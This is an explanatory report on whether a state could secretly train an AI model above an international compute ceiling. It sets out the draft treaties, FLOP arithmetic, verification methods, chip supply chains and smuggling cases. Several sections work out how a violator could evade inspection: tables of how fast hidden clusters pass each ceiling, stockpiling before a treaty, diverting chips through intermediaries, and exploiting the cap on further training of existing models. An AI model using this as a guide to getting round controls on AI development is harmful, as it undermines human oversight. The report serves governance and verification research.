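# Could a State Secretly Train a Frontier AI Model Above an Agreed Limit?

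## What a secret program would have to do

An international ceiling on AI training would be an agreement between governments to limit how large or how capable a model anyone may train. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, mostly out of concern that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control or give one country a dangerous lead. A state might sign one and then secretly train a bigger model. Whether the state could succeed depends partly on engineering, since the largest models need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and partly on spying, inspection and diplomacy.

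Whether a state could secretly train a model above the limit matters even to governments that intend to keep their word. A country that stops at the limit while a rival continues past it loses ground and gains nothing. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is under the same constraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that confidence to be missing from the first day, with China assuming that the United States is hiding chips and the United States assuming the same about China. Suspicion could then wreck the agreement even if neither country had a secret program. The proposals therefore emphasize verification, the checks each party uses to satisfy itself that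 the others are complying. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares this to the START treaties on nuclear arms, where Washington and Moscow also did not want to rely on each other's word.

### What a ceiling would limit

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and have written a full draft treaty, define a training run broadly. Their definition covers the first long run over a huge body of data and any later adjustment of the parameters, such as fine-tuning on a narrower task or reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. It also covers further training of models that existed before the treaty, so a state could break the agreement by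 training an old model past the limit.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The MIRI draft counts either the operations done or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the total on paper by switching formats.

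The speed of AI hardware is measured in FLOP per second and usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format. Hardware's speed in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of H100s that would match it. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected closely enough to train one model together. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e, roughly half a million dollars' worth of chips in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work on the same job over a network.

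Negotiators could set the limit in total FLOP, in FLOP per second, or by the model's capabilities. A limit on total FLOP applies directly to the training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. However, nobody can see the total from outside the building as it builds up over weeks. A cluster looks the same whether or not it has passed the limit.

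A limit on FLOP per second applies to the hardware, which inspectors can count. The two limits are connected by multiplication:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds of training}.$$

Scher and colleagues reason that if the cap on the size of unmonitored clusters is low enough, a banned training run on one of them would be infeasibly slow. Much of the difficulty for a secret program comes from this tradeoff between chips and time, because a state with fewer chips needs a longer run, which gives others more opportunity to notice it.

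Most of the worried parties care about what a model can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* frames the problem around the date at which developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". But an inspector needs the model to test its abilities, and a secret program would not hand it over. Nor can anyone reliably predict before a training run which dangerous abilities the model will have. The MIRI draft shows how a treaty might get around this. Its first article bans artificial superintelligence, which the second defines as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its computing limits is an attempt at superintelligence. Inspectors would count chips and operations, which become a worse measure of ability over time because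 better training methods reach the same ability with fewer FLOP.

### No ceiling is in force

As of December 2026, no state is bound by any such limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found eight proposals with detailed enforcement or verification measures. Four include computing thresholds, and the rest cover how to check compliance without specifying a threshold. Under the MIRI draft, one of the strictest, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above one threshold, monitors it above a lower one, gathers AI chips into monitored facilities and restricts some research. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement in which the two countries would declare their large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, with no cap.

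Diplomacy has not come close to producing either version. In September Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed that AI developers slow down, with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments as a third step, "to the extent this is possible" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The preparatory talks had covered a more modest proposal than a limit, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In November the two leaders added an understanding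 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither country has accepted any restriction on the size of the models it trains.

Nobody has yet cheated on an agreed limit or caught anyone cheating, so the evidence about how a secret program would fare is indirect. It comes from data center engineering, chip smuggling, what outsiders can already see, and older secret programs in other fields.

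### Three routes past a ceiling

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate the agreement must be under control. A violation then has to come from one of three places.

1. *Misuse of monitored chips.* The chips sit in a declared data center, one that the state has reported and opened to monitoring. The state runs a banned training job on them and passes it off as permitted work, such as answering users' queries with an existing model. Against this the proposals offer resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match.
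2. *New chips that never enter monitoring.* Chips leave the factory and go somewhere other than a declared data center, or come from a factory that nobody is watching. The remedy is to follow each chip from fabrication to installation and to refuse transfers to anyone outside the system.
3. *Existing chips that stay hidden.* The chips were already in the country when the agreement began, and the state never declared them. The other parties have to go and find them.

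For that search, they would rely heavily on national technical means, the arms-control term for intelligence methods a state can use without the other side's consent, such as satellites, thermal imaging and signal interception. Sales records, electricity data and informants would also help.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge the hidden stock of existing chips to be the weak point because there is no last resort against a cluster whose location nobody knows. By contrast, if inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data center is doing, they can have its power cut. If the parties lose track of new chips, they can halt production, because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Lowering the limit also makes hiding easier, since a violation can then fit into a smaller building, while monitored chips remain just as easy to watch.

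The analysis assumes that the controls work as designed, and doesn't address how the United States and China would each check that the other's domestic enforcement was genuine. This gap matters a good deal when the violator is a state, because a government running a secret program may be able to order its customs service to cooperate, while a smuggler would have to fool it. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, on the assumption that only specialized AI chips matter.

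A state could also drop the secrecy and expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues at MIRI treat open violation as a separate problem, to be met with sanctions and eventually more forceful action. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a state might do the slow preparatory work in secret and only the last stretch in the open. They admit that leaving AI chips in existence could make that last stretch, the breakout time, short, giving other countries little chance to intervene.

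However the program gets its chips, it must also house, power and cool them, keep them running for months, and employ people who know how to train a frontier model and will keep quiet about it. Each of these needs gives the other side something to look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, and groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

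### What would count as success

People who argue about whether a state "could get away with it" often have different outcomes in mind. A program might stay hidden until the model is trained. It might stay hidden for longer, until the state has gained an advantage by using the model for weapons, cyberattacks or further AI research. Or the other parties might see or strongly suspect the program but never be able to prove it exists.

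Suppose a state trains a model in a hidden cluster from January to August. In October, before anyone has used the model, an engineer defects with the training records, and the other parties force the state to shut the cluster down. The program stayed hidden long enough to train the model, but not long enough for the state to gain an advantage from it. If the engineer had brought no records, the state could have denied the engineer's account and kept going.

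Which outcome matters most depends on what the other parties fear. Scher and colleagues fear the model itself. They insist that the halt come before developers train a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones. For them, the October discovery is too late. Daley's case for advance warning assumes that a small lead in AI would not become a lasting monopoly. A government that believes this can expect to catch up even if it learns of a rival's model in October. If a lead turns out to be decisive, the same warning helps much less, and the timing of detection becomes as important as detection itself.

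Daley recounts a precedent for a secret program that rivals see but never prove, the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the only way to settle what had caused a suspicious tremor was to send inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not seismological findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed inspections.

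A large building with heavy cooling and a steady power supply poses a similar problem. It might hold a banned training run, a permitted data center that someone forgot to declare, or neither. The state's refusal to let inspectors in would not prove a violation, because an innocent state also has reasons to refuse. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. The procedure for ordering an inspection could be another obstacle. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Read on its own, that article would let either country block a search of its own territory.

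### The case for detection and the case against

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, thinks a large secret program would be hard to hide once governments were willing to look. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research, few enough for intelligence services to follow. Agencies from many countries would also be looking for the program, pooling supply-chain records, power data, inspections and informants. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote in 2025, and that their scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then. They expect it to become less effective the longer governments wait, as chips spread and training methods improve.

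AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is just as confident, and compares an unapproved training run under inspection to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works for data centers that inspectors already visit, but it is less useful for the hidden stock of chips, which inspectors would first have to find.

MIRI's argument depends heavily on its condition about political will, which includes willingness to accept intrusive inspections, fund large intelligence budgets and act on what they find. A government frightened enough of superintelligence to do all that would also have little reason to build it in secret. This reasoning does not apply to a government that signs under pressure or for access to chips and does not share the fear.

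Sceptics have a political objection and a technical one. The political objection is that states always cheat when the prize is large enough, and that the United States and China trust each other too little for a limit to hold. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Even Amodei, who wants the race slowed, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible as well as undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If states always cheat, we should expect attempts at secret training, as MIRI already does in its draft, but we can't infer from this how many would succeed.

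The technical objection is more damaging. On this view, computing is easier to hide than would-be monitors think, because a data center is a building with a power supply, and many buildings fit that description. Koopmanschap and Barten favor hardware controls, yet they conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state was actively concealing them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines clusters on the seabed, whose detectability had received no serious study before. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe verification mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

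Both camps can accept that a state could hide some chips. They disagree about whether it could hide enough of them, for long enough, to train a model above the limit.

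## The chips and time needed to exceed a ceiling

How many chips a secret program needs, and how long it must keep them running, depends mostly on how high the ceiling is. Splitting a cluster's speed into its parts turns the earlier formula into a product of four terms:

$$\text{total FLOP} = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips in the cluster and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. $P$ is the peak speed of one chip, the number of operations it could perform each second if it were never idle. For an H100 working in 16-bit format, $P$ is about $10^{15}$.

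The remaining term, $u$, is the share of that peak the cluster achieves in practice. Chips that train a model together spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so $u$ is always well below 1. The calculations here use 40%, which is a good result, and a secret program might do worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the first long training run on H800s, chips with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 20%, every run takes twice as long as at 40%.

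### Three levels of ceiling

The four proposals with a numerical ceiling differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling at $10^{25}$ FLOP and proposes a "pause button" for AI that relies partly on tamper-proof limits in the hardware. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both allow training up to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

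A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. At that rate, $10^{24}$ operations take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The rest of the table uses the same calculation.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| $10^{25}$ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
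| $10^{27}$ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Under MIRI's ceiling, a state with 10,000 hidden chips could break the agreement in about three days. Under a ceiling of $10^{27}$, the same chips would need eight years, and ten times as many would need most of a year. If the ceiling is low, the other parties have to find small clusters before training starts, because the run is too short to catch. A high ceiling gives them months to look for a larger cluster, but it also permits far more powerful models.

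The eight-year run is not realistic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training and hardware, sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months, which is close to the 290 days in the table. A government could tolerate a longer run than a company would because it has no customers waiting, but hardly one of eight years.

Some proposals also limit speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would ban anything faster than $10^{19}$ FLOP per second, which is 10,000 H100s at their peak. A cluster just inside that limit would need eight years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. If inspectors could enforce the speed limit, the limit on total FLOP would hardly matter for a single site. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and applies to running models.

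MIRI's limit of 16 H100e on unmonitored clusters has a similar effect. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. (Scher and colleagues put a run of $10^{22}$, the size at which their reporting rules begin, at about a week on 16 H100s. That needs nearly the full 16-bit peak. At 40% it takes 18 days.)

### Breaking a ceiling and gaining from it

A state that exceeds a ceiling doesn't necessarily gain anything by it. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Leading developers seldom publish such figures, and the largest run of 2026 may well be bigger. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so another year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by July 2026.

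MIRI's ceiling is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. It is also below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, twice Al Ramiah's ceiling. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027.

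So three days of secret training on 10,000 chips would give a state a model trained with less compute than one it could have downloaded for free. To match Grok 4's compute from scratch, it would need those chips for four years, or 100,000 chips for 145 days. A state could exceed a low ceiling quickly, but training a useful model would still take a large cluster and several months, unless the state could build on an existing model. This obstacle shrinks over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

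Sites as large as those in the million-chip column already exist. According to Epoch AI's database of data centers, Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing speed of about 1.1 million H100s, enough to pass a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 26 days at 40% of peak speed. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, which would pass the same ceiling in about two months. A state could hardly hide a site this large, but it could misuse a declared one, or expel the inspectors and finish training within weeks.

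Outsiders would have trouble telling how far above or below a ceiling a run had gone, even with good information about the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With $u$ at 40%, those ranges give $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, about half the bottom of that range. OpenAI was not hiding the model, and an inspector estimating a secret run from chips and dates would face the same uncertainty about $u$ and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

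### Compute beyond the final run

The times in the table cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before starting it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, use other models to generate training data, and train models they never release. Some jobs fail and have to start again.

Denain and Wu have the best published figures on the size of this other work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on compute for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with their estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

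| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies thus spent four to ten times as much on all their R&D compute as on final runs. Denain and Wu warn that these figures compare spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so their share of operations is smaller than their share of spending. Spending is still the better guide for a secret program. Companies rent chips by the hour, so their spending reflects idle time as well, and a state has to obtain and hide its chips even if they sit idle between experiments.

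Taken at face value, the ratios imply that a violator would need the chips for much longer than the final training run. If a 290-day final run on 100,000 chips were 22.6% of the work, the whole program would occupy those chips for three and a half years. At OpenAI's ratio, it would take about eight years.

A state could probably do better than that. OpenAI's budget paid for research on several kinds of product, and a secret program may want only one model. A developer that follows others can also skip experiments whose results it already knows from publications, rumors or the behavior of rival models. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train on. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model,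 Hailuo, and drops to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu call the evidence that catching up is cheaper inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. For a state that copies known methods, four times the final run seems a more sensible guess than ten.

The hidden chips and time needed also depend on whether the experiments have to be secret. Aguirre's counting rules leave out trial models that developers train and then discard, and his example ban requires registration only above $10^{25}$ FLOP. A test using 1% of the compute of a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would just avoid registration. Under these rules, a state could do most of its research openly in declared data centers and keep the hidden cluster for the final run. MIRI's draft is much stricter. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who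 check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A state would have to test new methods in very small runs or on the hidden cluster.

During reinforcement learning, producing the model's many trial attempts uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at no more than 20% of their peak speed in this stage. At 10%, a given number of FLOP takes four times as long as in the table of ceilings.

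After training, the state has to run the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and running models for roughly a billion users. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as a hidden cluster of 100,000. A secret program doesn't have to serve the public, and it can run the finished model on the same cluster once training ends. But any advantage comes from running many copies for a long time, and the cluster has to stay hidden for that period too.

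### What an existing model saves

A state can start from an existing model, either by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, or by stealing the parameters of a private one. Either way, it gets the result of the first long training run without using the compute that run required.

The saving depends on the ceiling and the model. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly forty times MIRI's ceiling but only 4% of $10^{27}$. A stolen model trained with as much computation as Grok 4 would save far more for a state aiming at $10^{27}$, since half the computation would already be done. On 100,000 chips, that would cut the training time from 290 days to 145.

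The proposals count this inherited compute differently. Aguirre adds the compute used to train the original model to all compute used later, including for preparing new data. If a small model learns from a large one's output, he counts the training compute of both. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. They had little choice, because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

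This lower cap is the easiest part of the proposals to break. Running at 40% of peak performance, 10,000 H100s would pass it in seven hours. Even 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored, would pass it in about six months, or in two years at 10% of peak, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning.

A modest amount of further training can also matter a good deal. OpenAI made its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by giving existing models more training. Epoch AI, in its estimate of OpenAI's spending, assumed that this took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the original model. For a model the size of GPT-4o, trained with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, that is roughly $4 \times 10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, all of it above MIRI's cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 10% of peak would need between four days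 and about four months to do this further training.

The state would also start with a fairly capable model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best private models in cyber capabilities. A state could have that open-weight model on the first day of an agreement without hiding any chips. It could also use the model to write code and generate training data, and so need fewer experiments of its own.

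Building on someone else's model has limits. The number of parameters is normally fixed when training begins, and each further round of training tends to improve the model less than the one before. A state can do a lot with a borrowed model and a small cluster if it only wants to catch up or improve one skill, but to go well beyond every existing model, it will probably have to do a long initial training run of its own.

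### From stockpile to finished model

Before training can begin, the state has to gather the chips and put them in a building. GlobeSt, a property news site, reports that the large AI data centers in Epoch AI's database go from construction to operation in just over a year to about 3.6 years. These sites are gigawatt-scale, big enough for very roughly a million H100s, so the figures are a loose guide to a cluster a tenth of the size.

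Epoch AI measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show work on the land, and it assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and first operation. During that time workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. A site usually starts operating before it is complete, so a program could run its experiments in the first hall while builders finish the others.

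Using an existing building saves much of this time. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI set up its first Memphis data center in 122 days by converting a disused Electrolux factory, while other companies' large clusters took around 15 months. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming for gigawatt scale in 12 months at its next site, Colossus 2. These companies could buy equipment and hire contractors openly.

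A state that had already collected 100,000 H100s and wanted to pass a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have its model between 1.8 and 4.4 years after breaking ground on a new building, counting only construction and the final run. Converting a factory at xAI's pace would cut this to about 14 months. Experiments that could not overlap with construction would add to both figures, and the state would gain nothing until it used the model. With 10,000 chips and a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the final run would be so short that preparing the site would take nearly all the time.

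These schedules all assume that work begins after the agreement takes effect. A state that expects a ceiling can buy the chips and build the site while both are still legal, then leave the site off its declaration. After that, it needs time only for the training itself. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days after entry into force to find, list and consolidate its chips. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s that was already running could reach forty times the draft's training limit.

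Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build what it would take to attempt superintelligence if the existing chips and the supply chain behind them were decommissioned. They decided against proposing decommissioning because the same chips run the AI models people already use.

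## Getting chips that nobody is counting

Whenever a state starts collecting chips, it has to get them from a handful of companies, and very few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model together, could let many small sites do the work of a large one. If inspectors know how many chips left each factory and where they went, they can tell when some are missing.

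### Where inspectors could count

| Step | Main firms | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Huawei | Orders placed with factories |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered and installed |
| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC in China | Silicon wafers started, working chips, rejects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks made and shipped |
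| Packaging | TSMC | Processors joined to their memory |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Serial numbers and buyers |
| Customers | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Chips installed at each site |

The middle of the chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. TSMC joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC of comparable scale for this step.

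Counting at several steps lets inspectors check one number against another. If the memory makers shipped enough HBM for a million processors but inspectors find only 900,000 processors in data centers, someone has to account for the difference.

The ends of the supply chain are harder to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but a treaty that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss a growing share of them. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, with the combined computing speed of 2 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of 5% of those TPUs, they would be missing 40,000 chips, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. As each generation gets faster, fewer chips are needed to match that speed.

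At the customer end, servers can pass through several resellers before anyone switches them on. Scher and Thiergart discuss having new chips report their own location. Computers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. This relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the location. Also, most of the chips a state could hide in the next few years already exist and don't have this feature.

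### Chips bought before the agreement

The simplest source of uncounted chips is the stock a state already has. China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, going by the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If it set aside one chip in twenty, a secret program would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to pass even a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP within a year.

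The stock has probably grown a lot since. American regulators have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on Nvidia's dealings with China. The registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building.

Legal chip purchases leave sales records. If a company bought 50,000 chips and declares 45,000, inspectors can look up the sale and ask about the other 5,000. If the company says they broke, inspectors can ask to see them. Smuggled chips are more useful to a secret program because the seller's records list them under a different owner, often in another country. A state could declare every chip it bought legally and hide only the smuggled ones.

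A party planning to cheat could stockpile chips before a ceiling took effect, and it would have plenty of notice because governments would negotiate for months at least. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), before American restrictions tightened, Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors, and built up a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Sellers would see a sudden rise in orders, but it would be hard to interpret because honest companies would also rush to buy before the deadline.

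Counting in H100e can understate how useful an old stock of chips is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. Those chips equal only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 moves data to and from memory quickly, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model. Fast memory would also help with the trial attempts in reinforcement learning, so a state that wanted to improve an existing model might get more out of hidden H20s than their H100e count suggests.

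### Diversion through intermediaries

The best evidence on how chips go missing comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China. (Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so its H100e differ slightly from a count based on 16-bit speed.)

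Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the amount of smuggling from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each one handled. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

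The agreement between them is encouraging, but both depend on guesses. The most important is the share of smuggling that is discovered, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI had little evidence for these figures and based them partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

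Two cases account for most of the documented total. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to brokers. The front company could not store or use so many. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China.

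The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 processors, which may not actually be missing, would be around 111,000 H100e. By December 2026 the known shipments had reached at least $7.5 billion, and the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation into whether the chips had gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. After two years of journalism, a company audit and a federal investigation, the location of the 50,000 processors has not been publicly established.

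In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to ship top chips to foreign data centers that serve large Chinese clients. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which is a legal alternative to smuggling them. Renting would do little for a secret program if a treaty covered the host country, because inspectors would count the chips there.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes the trade in more detail. Kondi wrote it for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, and used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three pathways.

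- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without credentials.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Layers of corporate ownership made it hard to tell who controlled an importer. The example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

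The first two pathways total about $15 million, less than 1% of the alleged Supermicro sales. Kondi counted only chips the documents mentioned explicitly and expects the true volume to be much higher. Public records are useful for learning how the trade works, but they cover very little of it.

Buyers also leave records. WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business data, examined 3,800 procurement records and found more than 500 instances of Chinese military units seeking Nvidia chips by name or specification, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. They included units that simulate nuclear explosions and carry out cyberattacks. These are requests, and WireScreen draws no conclusion about whether suppliers delivered the chips. Bloomberg found plans in public records for data centers in China's western deserts, and Quartz reports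 that Chinese firms meant to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen sites there. Those plans don't establish that the firms obtained the chips either.

### How far smuggling resembles cheating on a treaty

Smuggling is fairly weak evidence that a state could hide chips from treaty inspectors. Smugglers have to deceive the exporting country, but they can stop hiding the chips once they reach China, where selling them is legal. That is why dealers could advertise online and military units could publish tenders. Chinese customs even recorded some of the trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China logged $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia logged only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Much of what outsiders know about the smuggling comes from people who had no reason to hide it.

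While using its chips, a secret program would have to hide them from inspectors entitled to look for them. It would also have to bring the chips together, and many of the smuggled chips went to different buyers in small lots. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300.

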